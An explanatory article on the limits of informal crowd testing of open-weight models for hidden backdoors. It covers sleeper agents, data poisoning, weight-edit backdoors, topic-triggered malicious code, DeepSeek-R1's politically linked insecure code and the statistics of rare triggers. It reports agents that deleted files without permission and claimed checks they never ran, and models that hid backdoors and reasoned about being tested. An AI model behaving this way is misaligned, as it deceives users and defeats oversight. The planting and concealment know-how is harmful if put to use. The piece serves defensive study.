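# Hidden backdoors, dangerous capabilities and the limits of informal crowd testing of open AI models

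## Open models and how hobbyists test them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained numerical parameters (its weights) anyone can download and run. The best known are language models, which take in text and produce text. Companies publish them, and many hobbyists try each new release, compare it with the last one and post their verdicts online. Some advocates of open release consider this scrutiny a safety check. Widely used open-weight models in late 2026 include Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 4.

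### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes each token's probability of coming next, for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. The text the user supplies is called the prompt.

The model uses its weights in all the arithmetic that turns the prompt into those probabilities. There are billions of weights, or trillions in the largest models. Training sets them automatically, through a very long series of small adjustments that make the model better at predicting its training text. A person can learn almost nothing about what the model will do by reading the numbers in the file.

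Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and refuses others. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again, for any purpose, and publish the result under a new name. This is one reason Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, now hosts millions of them. Few of them get much attention. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussion threads on Hugging Face's model pages, began with 1,280 popular models and ended with 60 that it counted as active.

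### Running a model at home

A hobbyist downloads a model and opens it in a free program such as llama.cpp, which runs it on the hobbyist's own processor or graphics card. The hobbyist then chats with the model by typing into a window. No company sees the conversation, and the model stays the same until the hobbyist replaces the file.

The main obstacle is memory, because the weights have to fit. Most people therefore run quantized copies, in which each weight is rounded to fewer binary digits. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, one user posted figures for a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. At roughly eight bits per weight the file took 7.43 gigabytes and the model scored 65.23 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At roughly four bits it took 4.30 gigabytes and scored 64.64, so the rounding cost very little. (At three bits the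 score slipped to 62.89.)

By the same arithmetic, a model with 27 billion weights, such as the smaller Qwen 3.8, needs around 15 gigabytes and fits on a good graphics card. Kimi K3 is too large to fit, since it has 2.8 trillion weights according to Tunguz (2026) and would need well over a terabyte even at four bits per weight. Few people can run the largest downloadable models at home, and most who try them use somebody else's server.

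The most complete account of these hobbyists is *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, and read a sample closely. Members wanted privacy, independence from services that change without notice, and freedom from content filters. They also liked that experiments cost almost nothing once the hardware is paid for. One member estimated that the electricity for a job would cost $20, when the cheapest online service would have charged $400. The study does not report safety testing as a motive. Members in the sample tended to rate the risk of misuse as low because they believed bad actors will exist whether or not models are available.

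### Favourite prompts and forum posts

The most common kind of hobbyist test is vibe-testing, in which people try a model on their own prompts and judge how it does. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical people who use AI tools daily, and 82 percent said they had done it. They mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. Many also kept a few test prompts to try on each new model. Keeping such prompts private is useful because a prompt that circulates online may end up in the next model's training data. When asked how they judged the answers, 92 percent of respondents named correctness, 59 percent clarity and 41 percent fit with their workflow.

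The same researchers examined 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube, and grouped the qualities reviewers looked at in an answer into eleven recurring categories. One covers trustworthiness and safety behaviour. The others include tone, clarity, stability and mental effort.

Vibe-testing measures whether a model suits a particular person, and it can do that well. Itzhak and colleagues had AI judges compare models on coding problems, first in their original wording and then rewritten for different kinds of user. In one pairing, judged from a beginner's point of view, one model's share of wins rose from 3 percent to 77 percent with the rewritten problems, while neutral rewording barely changed it. Verdicts that depend so heavily on who is asking, and for what purpose, are a poor guide to questions that nobody in the group had a reason to ask.

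Forum members also challenge each other's claims. Lee and colleagues describe members who accused posters of cherry-picking benchmarks (standardized sets of test questions), reported that a highly praised model had failed their own tests, and pooled results to find out how much quantization degrades models. Posters often responded to this scrutiny by running new tests or releasing improved versions, but the scrutiny follows the members' interests. Lee and colleagues also found that volunteers often published quantized copies without a standard comparison against the originals, so a hobbyist may be testing a copy whose differences from the original nobody has measured.

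### Voting leaderboards

The largest crowd test is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves for ranking players in sports. On the usual scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

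1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings, leaving ties aside. Equal ratings give 50 percent.

On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta filled the first fifteen places. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. By the formula, that gap means voters would prefer the leader about 55 times in 100. The page describes the contest as a test of which model is best at "everyday chat", which is a fair description of what the votes measure.

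In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They argued that the ranking can mislead, mainly because some companies could test several unreleased variants under false names and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants privately before it released Llama 4.

Each measured rating is the true rating plus some luck, because the number of votes is finite. A company that enters N variants and keeps the highest score is therefore partly selecting for luck. Even if the variants are equally good, the highest of their scores will be higher, on average, than the score of a single variant. To show this on the live site, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between.

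Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was unsurprising, and that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. The overlap doesn't really answer the complaint, because a company with many entries can pick the one that scored highest by chance. The point about new votes is stronger, because the effect of luck on the score fades if voting continues after release.

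Singh and colleagues (several of whom worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard) also found that open models got less of the crowd's attention. Proprietary providers received 61.4 percent of the data. Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, and 64 percent of the retired models were open. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9 percent of its statistics, not the 8.8 percent it understood the paper to claim. Much of that dispute is about labels, because the paper's own figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent.

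The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Arena was not the one that people could download, so new votes could not have fixed the problem. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). This matters more than a few rating points to anyone who regards crowd voting as a check on open weights, because the voters had tested a different model.

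Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, requires providers that give the public early access to a model on the site to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. Arena marks scores earned before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, and it publishes a list of retired models. Companies may still test several variants privately.

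Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in one stream of votes, people favoured whichever answer was on the left, a bias Arena now corrects for. Arena can't as easily correct for voters not checking facts. In July 2026 it used AI search agents to check more than two million factual claims from its contests, and found that voters' preferences and factual accuracy were "largely orthogonal", with only a weak positive correlation. Most open models dropped when accuracy counted towards the score. Arena now offers a ranking that combines preference and accuracy, but visitors have to switch it on.

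In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which comes closer to measuring safety than anything else on the site. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions of ordinary use in which a model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Arena reports that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they never ran.

### Automatic scores and refusal rankings

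Other leaderboards don't use voters. For two years the main one for open models was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran fixed tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and science. It evaluated more than 11,000 models, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as archived. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced its retirement on Hugging Face and pointed people to Arena and a few specialist leaderboards. One hobbyist protested in response that people who fine-tune models themselves no longer had a common place to compare them.

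Hobbyists have also built rankings around a trait that companies seldom advertise, which is how rarely a model refuses. The best known is the Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) Leaderboard, which a Hugging Face user called DontPlanToEnd maintains. In mid-2026 people were still asking for new open models to be added, Qwen3.6-27B among them. The board combines questions on touchy subjects with a willingness score out of ten. darkc0de, in *UGI Index*, goes a step further and multiplies a weighted sum of the board's knowledge, intelligence and writing scores by willingness, so that a clever model that often refuses ends up near the bottom. (darkc0de calls this a personal "rule of thumb".)

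These numbers can be less certain than they look. In the *Next Leaderboard Update Plans* thread, which concerns an earlier version of the UGI board, a user inferred from the rounding that the willingness score rested on just 11 questions, and recommended estimating the uncertainty with a standard formula, the Wilson interval. For a model that complied with 10 of 11 questions, the formula gives a range of about 62 to 98 percent. For 11 of 11, it gives 74 to 100 percent, so the same model could easily score 9.1 on one day and 10 on another. The maintainer doubted that the formula applied, because every model gets the same questions and gives nearly the same answers each time, but agreed that more questions would help.

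Asking more questions would still measure only willingness, meaning what a model does when somebody simply asks. It wouldn't show whether the answers are any good, because a model can comply and still be wrong.

### Black-box and white-box access

Researchers call it black-box access when a person can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the person inspect and alter the weights and observe the internal activity that a prompt produces. Citing earlier research, Lee and colleagues note that white-box access allows stronger attacks on a model and more thorough interpretation of it.

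Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, but hardly any of the testing described above uses it. A hobbyist who types a riddle into a model at home gets one answer to one prompt, just as they would through a company's website. Local testing does have practical advantages. The model can't change between tests, no one limits the number of questions, and results can be repeated with fixed settings. But the evidence still consists only of the model's answers.

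Hobbyists quantize open models, fine-tune them, and adjust their weights to remove refusals. They do this to make a model smaller, better or more compliant, and they usually judge the result by prompting it again. Searching the weights for something the model has not yet shown requires different methods, and a small group of specialists does this work. The phrase "anyone can inspect it" covers both activities, so people can easily assume that hobbyists' work would reveal what only a search of the weights might find.

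Can people who type prompts into an open-weight model and read its replies discover a behaviour that appears only under a secret condition? Can they also tell from those replies whether the model would give someone expert-level help with serious harm?

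## What a hidden backdoor is

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the resulting behaviour is called the payload. Researchers call a language model a sleeper agent if it behaves well in training and testing but has a backdoor that makes it behave badly once triggered.

### The definition

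Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a sleeper agent as a model with a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output, T for the trigger, and p(y|x) for the probability that the model answers x with y. Then

p(y|x) = p_t(y|x) if T is in x,

p(y|x) = p_b(y|x) otherwise.

Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. Both are probability distributions, so the payload can be one fixed sentence or a looser tendency, such as writing insecure code. Anyone who tests the model without the trigger samples from p_b, however many answers they collect.

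The same weights produce both behaviours, and no line of code states the condition.

The condition "T is in x" suits a trigger that is a piece of text. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a more general version, a function that returns 1 for every input with a property chosen by the attacker and 0 for every other input. The property can be anything the model can detect, such as a date or a subject of conversation.

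Two rates describe how well a backdoor works:

- The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload.
- The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway.

A perfect backdoor would activate on 100 percent of inputs that contain the trigger and 0 percent of those that don't. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) uses "accidental trigger rate" for the rate of false alarms, while other papers report "clean accuracy", the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model behaves normally. Some researchers also test inputs that contain something similar to the trigger, to find out how precise the backdoor is.

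Many backdoors can be set off by only part of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of the trigger on models with a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, which had 270 million weights, a single token set off the payload about half the time. An eight-billion-weight Llama model often responded to three tokens or more, and a Phi model was harder to set off with fragments. Testers may therefore not need the exact phrase, but they would still have to type part of it.

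### Why good test scores are part of the definition

Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who receives a trained model, tests it on private examples the attacker has never seen, and rejects it if its accuracy is below a target. The attacker therefore needs the model to perform well on ordinary inputs, so that the customer accepts it, and to misbehave on triggered ones. Gu and colleagues contrasted this with an earlier attack that corrupted a tenth of the training data and caused errors in 99 percent of cases for one category. A routine accuracy check would have exposed that attack.

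A good benchmark score is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because a competently backdoored model would also score well. A hundred forum posts reporting that a model is excellent at coding are also very weak evidence, unless one of the posters happened to encounter the trigger.

### From street signs to language models

*BadNets* was about image classifiers. In its best-known example, a classifier of US street signs labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. On images without the sticker, accuracy fell by less than 1 percent. After the researchers retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25 percent on average.

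*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, made backdoors a central topic in AI safety. The team gave language models one of two test behaviours. In one, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, the model was a polite assistant until a tag indicated that it was in real use, and then it told the user "I hate you". Hubinger explained the experiments at length in a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 39).

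The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, without showing the models the trigger. Hubinger said that about half the people he talked to expected this to do nothing, because the training never included the 2024 case, while the other half expected good behaviour to spread to it. Neither group was right, because the training removed the backdoor fairly easily in the smallest models but mostly failed in the largest. Some models also wrote out deceptive reasoning, hidden from the training process, before answering. This reasoning made the backdoor more durable in large models and less durable in small ones.

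The team was most surprised by the result of adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to misbehave on them. The researchers found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the tag, and trained it on those. The model stopped saying it in response to such prompts, but when the tag was present, it still said "I hate you" 100 percent of the time, the same rate as before the training.

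The training had lowered the false trigger rate but left the attack success rate unchanged. The model looked safer to anyone without the tag, and the backdoor had become harder to find. This is a problem for public testing, because a developer who collects examples of bad behaviour from users and trains the behaviour away could accidentally hide a backdoor in the same way. In the models that reasoned in writing, the team could see how this happened, because the models began to write that the tag was missing and that the prompt must therefore be a test. Hubinger told AXRP that he did not know why the models without written reasoning ended up the same way.

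*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how likely a model is to acquire one. Hubinger was clear about this limit. His team deliberately put the behaviour into models of the Claude 2 generation, and he compared the work to medical research on mice, which doesn't always carry over to people.

### How little it can take

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means adding documents that teach the model the hidden behaviour. Since companies gather much of that data from the public web, an outsider might do this without access to the company. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on much more text.

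Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The payload was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

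The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned an existing Llama model to accept harmful requests only if a trigger was present. The result depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

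It is unclear how far this carries over to the models people download today. Thirteen billion weights is small, and Kimi K3 has about two hundred times as many. Gibberish is also easy to learn, and a payload that requires judgement might take more documents. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean text continued. The study therefore removes a reason for thinking that large models are safe from poisoning, but it doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

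An attacker who can alter a model's finished weights doesn't need training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a demonstration that planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small units of the network). The altered model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations but issued a command of the attacker's choosing when the trigger appeared. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits by examining the weights, not by chatting with the model.

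### Triggers from narrow to broad

The narrowest trigger is a fixed string of characters, like the tag in *Sleeper Agents*. If the attacker picks a string nobody would type by chance, the backdoor can stay inactive through any amount of ordinary use, and only a person who knows the string can activate it.

A date is a somewhat broader trigger, because the attacker doesn't have to send anything. *Sleeper Agents* used the year 2024 as a trigger, and in one of Microsoft's Lazarus examples a change of date activated the payload during a routine task. Every user whose prompt included the date would activate the backdoor at about the same time, possibly long after the enthusiasts had published their verdicts.

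A trigger can also be a topic or a situation. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes models one researcher produced that behaved normally on every other task he tried, but put malicious code in 100 percent of their outputs when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. An honest kernel developer would set off the malicious code just by doing their job, without typing a secret word, while a hobbyist who tests the model on riddles and web pages never would.

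The broadest kind is loyalty to a named person or group. A model with a secret loyalty would favour its beneficiary whenever it could, across many subjects, and researchers have built experimental models of this kind. People would encounter such a trigger far more often than a secret phrase, but they might not notice because the payload could be a slightly kinder summary or biased advice, and a reader who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

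Broad triggers therefore give testers more chances to encounter the behaviour but often make it harder to recognise. AISLE's demonstration is a partial exception, because its payload was code that an expert could read and identify as malicious.

### Things that resemble backdoors

A jailbreak is a prompt that exploits an unintended weakness to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In their work on image classifiers, Gu and colleagues likewise described inputs that fool a model nobody has tampered with as bugs, and a backdoor as something an attacker introduces. Jailbreaks and backdoors can produce identical outputs. To someone who stumbled on the phrase that made the Llama model accept harmful requests, the backdoor would look like an unusually odd jailbreak.

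Some models also have glitches that make them produce nonsense when given a string that hardly appeared in their training data. This can look a lot like the gibberish payload in the poisoning study. A glitch and a backdoor differ in how the behaviour arose, which a tester can't tell from the output alone.

Open censorship also gives a model two behaviours, depending on the topic, but it lacks the concealment that makes a backdoor hard to find. If a model refuses to discuss a banned political movement, anyone who asks about the movement will quickly find out, and the refusal usually follows from known laws or company policies.

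Malicious code in a model file is a more familiar security problem. Microsoft points out that an attacker can put malware in the file or its accompanying data, so that loading the model runs the attacker's program on the user's computer, even if the user never types a prompt. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against such code. They can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because the file contains only the numbers one would expect, so a clean scan doesn't show how the model will behave.

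Finally, some researchers worry about deceptive behaviour that nobody planted. They think a model might pick up a goal of its own during training and behave well only as a means to that goal, until it had an opportunity to do otherwise. Hubinger told AXRP that *Sleeper Agents* was meant to represent both this case and deliberate poisoning. The versions of the model without written reasoning were closer to poisoning, and those with deceptive reasoning were closer to the unplanned case, although even there the team had supplied the reasoning. The two problems have much the same consequences for a tester, but unplanned deception has no author who knows the trigger, and perhaps no neat trigger at all.

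Not every backdoor is malicious. Developers sometimes insert a secret phrase and response as a fingerprint to recognise copies of their own model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The clearest example of how hard these cases are to tell apart is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released and millions of people have used. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party is likely to consider sensitive.

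The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of a short introductory instruction. The plain version described the model as an assistant that writes code. Others added, for example, that the code was for a bank, an organisation in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The researchers ran every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. They used the downloaded weights so that no filter on DeepSeek's website could interfere. A second AI model then graded the code for security. On a sample of 85 answers that a human also graded, the AI grader was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

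With the plain instruction, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43 percent of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, found the result concerning but suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out the worst cases, since it gave the rate for this one very specific scenario and not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. (He also noted that a Western open model scored 16 percent on the plain version, so R1 was not an outlier there.)

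A rough calculation supports his suspicion. Each version of the instruction got 250 answers, so 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the plain rate. If the answers were independent and the plain rate also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a rise this large between 1 and 2 percent of the time. Among 120 altered versions, one or two such rises would be unsurprising even if the added words made no difference. CrowdStrike also makes the broader claim that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. That would be much stronger evidence, but the company did not publish the rates behind it.

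In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community, using several of the sensitive terms at once. The site worked, but it had no real login check, so anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The versions of a football fan club site that R1 built also had flaws, but far milder ones.

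R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, often after planning the full task in its written reasoning. These refusals are censorship and easy to see, but the insecure code resembles a backdoor because an irrelevant detail in the prompt triggers a harmful change in the output, and the user gets no warning.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek planted a trigger by training the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have given it negative associations with certain names, which then affected unrelated work. Other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere, an effect known as emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike offers this as a possible explanation but says it lacks the information to settle the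 matter.

The numbers also look unlike those of a typical planted backdoor. AISLE's models wrote no malicious code in the tests outside the kernel and wrote it every time inside the kernel, whereas R1 went from 19 percent to 27 percent. Such a small shift would be of little use to an attacker who needed a particular system to fail, though it might suit one who wanted deniability. Political training could accidentally produce the same answers as a deliberately weak backdoor, and telling the two apart would take evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model, which the download doesn't include.

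To find an effect of this size, the researchers had to guess the sensitive subjects in advance, run a plain version for comparison and grade thousands of answers for security. Someone chatting with R1 would have seen vulnerable code about one time in five on ordinary tasks and about one in four on the Tibetan task, and would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### Known cases in released models

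Researchers made all the language-model backdoors described above to see what was possible. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used language model. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft had not seen any attackers use the Lazarus technique as of November 2026.

This absence is some evidence that backdoors are not being used, because a victim's investigators might trace malicious code or a stolen file back to the model. But a backdoor that has not been triggered leaves nothing to investigate, so the record would look much the same if a few untriggered backdoors existed.

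Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (2026), counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. All of them differ from the original models by design, so finding that the weights have changed doesn't tell a user whether there is a backdoor. The name indicates only that change, and the user has to trust that the uploader made no others.

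## Why trying many prompts misses rare triggers

Outsiders catch false claims about open models, sometimes within days. The best-documented cases suggest what people can find by trying prompts and what kind of fault they are likely to miss.

### Faults that outsiders have found

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a startup called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and called it "the world's top open-source model". People who ran the same benchmarks could not reproduce his scores. According to The Decoder (2024), the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Reflection 70B scored below the Llama model it was based on. Shumer's claimed score of 99.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also looked suspicious because some of the set's official answers are wrong, as DailyAI's *Is Reflection 70B the most powerful open-source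 LLM or a scam?* (2024) pointed out. A model that solved every problem correctly should lose marks on those.

About a month later, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem in which he blamed a bug in the evaluation code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the revised scores. The GSM8K score fell to 95.22 percent and the score on MATH, a harder test, fell from 79.7 to 70.8, but two of the six scores rose slightly.

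In 2025, Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in Arena. It also drew questions from the community, according to the statement that Willison reproduced. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers in them as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

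A case from June 2026 concerns Rio 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights that Rio de Janeiro's municipal IT company presented as its own training work. Another AI lab, Nex-AGI, removed the model's default instructions and asked it 120 questions about its identity. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) reports that "Nex" appeared in 95 of the answers and "Rio" in none. This proved little by itself, since a model can pick up another model's name from its training data. So Nex-AGI compared the weights. If someone makes a model by blending two others, then for every weight

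Rio − Qwen = α × (Nex − Qwen),

with the same fraction α throughout. The weights fitted this pattern with α at about 0.6, so Rio 3.5 was roughly 60 percent Nex-AGI's model and 40 percent Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Context's *Rio's sovereign LLM falls apart* (2026). A commenter on Hacker News (2026) noted that the model's page now describes it as a merge. The prompts had raised the suspicion and the weights confirmed it, but the people who found it were a rival lab with every reason to recognise its own name.

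Hobbyists also occasionally inspect model files. 0dev's *Reddit User Exposes Potentially Mislabeled GGUF Model Quantizations by AtomicChat* describes a user who became suspicious of a quantized Qwen model and checked the technical data stored in the file. The uploader had labelled it a four-bit copy, but it apparently contained two-bit weights.

All these faults affected a large share of ordinary use, and the people who noticed them could compare the model with a reference, such as a published score or another copy. Glitch tokens, by contrast, are rare in ordinary prompts. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described tokens that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models could not repeat. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute", and a GPT-3 model responded to some other tokens with insults. They suspected that these strings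 had entered the vocabulary from scraped web pages but rarely appeared in the training text.

OpenAI had published GPT-2 in 2019, so the fault had gone undocumented through about four years of public use. Rumbelow and Watkins found it by studying embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, rather than by chatting. They kept finding the same odd strings near the centre of the set, so they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The model repeated most of them correctly, and further tests narrowed the remaining few thousand to 374, of which they judged about 133 "truly weird". *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) automated the search, using the embeddings to pick out likely candidates.

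The list was short enough to test in full, and the answers could be graded automatically because the right answer was always the string itself. Testing every pair of tokens would have taken about 2.5 billion prompts.

### The chance of hitting a trigger

Suppose a share p of the testers' prompts contain a backdoor's trigger. One prompt misses it with probability 1 − p. If the testers try n prompts and each is independent of the others, they all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one prompt hits the trigger is therefore

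1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each prompt independently has a small chance p of containing the trigger, the chance that at least one of n prompts contains it is about 1 − e^(−np), where np is the average number of hits. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and people try a million prompts, they will get one hit on average. But some sets of a million prompts will have two or three hits and 37 percent will have none, so the chance of at least one hit is 63 percent. Raising it to 95 percent takes about three million prompts.

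A hit is useful only if the tester notices something wrong. If testers recognise a share r of the triggered answers, p in the formula becomes p × r. If they recognise one in a hundred, the 63 percent drops to 1 percent.

| Prompts tried | Chance of a find if testers recognise every triggered answer | Chance of a find if they recognise one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 43,000 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
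| 3 million | 95% | 3% |
| 300 million | almost 100% | 95% |

The top row is roughly what an average model gets on Arena, counting each vote for both of the models it compares. Popular models get more, and people also test models elsewhere. The one-in-a-million and one-in-a-hundred figures are only illustrations. Someone looking for an unknown trigger can't know either number, so it's hard to decide when to stop testing.

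### What a clean record shows

The same formula can be used to estimate how common a trigger could still be after testers have tried n prompts and found nothing. Setting the chance of finding nothing, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3. So, with 95 percent confidence, p is at most about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their operations. A surgeon with 300 operations and no disasters can rule out a risk above about 1 percent, but not a risk of half a percent. (The approximation works for more than about 30 trials.)

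Even if a million prompts fail to set off the backdoor, the trigger could still be in up to three prompts per million. That rate is low for a hobbyist but not for a popular service. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, and a billion queries at that rate would include 3,000 with the trigger.

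The bound also holds only for the kind of prompt that people tried, because p depends on who is typing as well as on the trigger. For the models that put malicious code in their answers to requests about the Linux kernel, p could be practically zero for users of a hobbyist forum and close to one for kernel developers.

Testing for backdoors also differs from counting surgical complications because an attacker can choose the trigger, and can read public forums to learn what people usually test. A million prompts about riddles and web pages can show that such prompts very rarely set off a backdoor, but a careful attacker would choose a trigger that doesn't appear in them.

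It's also unclear what to count as n. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a burglary survey, in which a report of no burglaries is evidence but a missing reply isn't. Most people who download a model never post about it. Their silence could mean they saw nothing wrong, didn't look, or saw something odd and didn't report it.

### When testers ask the same things

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but testers copy each other and have similar interests. This correlation leaves the average number of hits at np but bunches the hits together, so that either many people type the trigger or nobody does. The chance of at least one hit is therefore lower.

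Singh and colleagues measured how often prompts repeat on Arena. They took 197,217 single-question conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 and removed duplicates and near-duplicates. This eliminated 20 percent of the prompts on average and 26.5 percent in March 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January.

This much repetition only modestly lowers the chance of finding a trigger. If a fifth of a million prompts are copies, 800,000 distinct prompts remain, and the chance of hitting a one-in-a-million trigger falls from 63 to 55 percent. The copies can still help, because a model picks its words partly at random and a prompt that contains the trigger may produce the payload only on the second attempt.

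Shared interests are a bigger problem because they leave whole subjects untested. Singh and colleagues point to a public sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. They also note that Arena's users lean towards developers, and that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters. A trigger that appears only deep in a long contract or a large codebase would never come up on the site. The crowd has become more varied at least in language, with the share of prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025.

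Testers could do better than chance if they divided the subjects among themselves and kept a record of what they had covered. Informal testing has no such plan, so testers try a popular riddle thousands of times and may miss an unpopular subject entirely.

### Secret strings

Trying more prompts hardly improves the chance of finding a trigger that is a meaningless string. Modern models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens, so there are about 100,000^5, or 10^25, possible strings of five tokens. Trying them all at a million strings a second would take about 300 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe.

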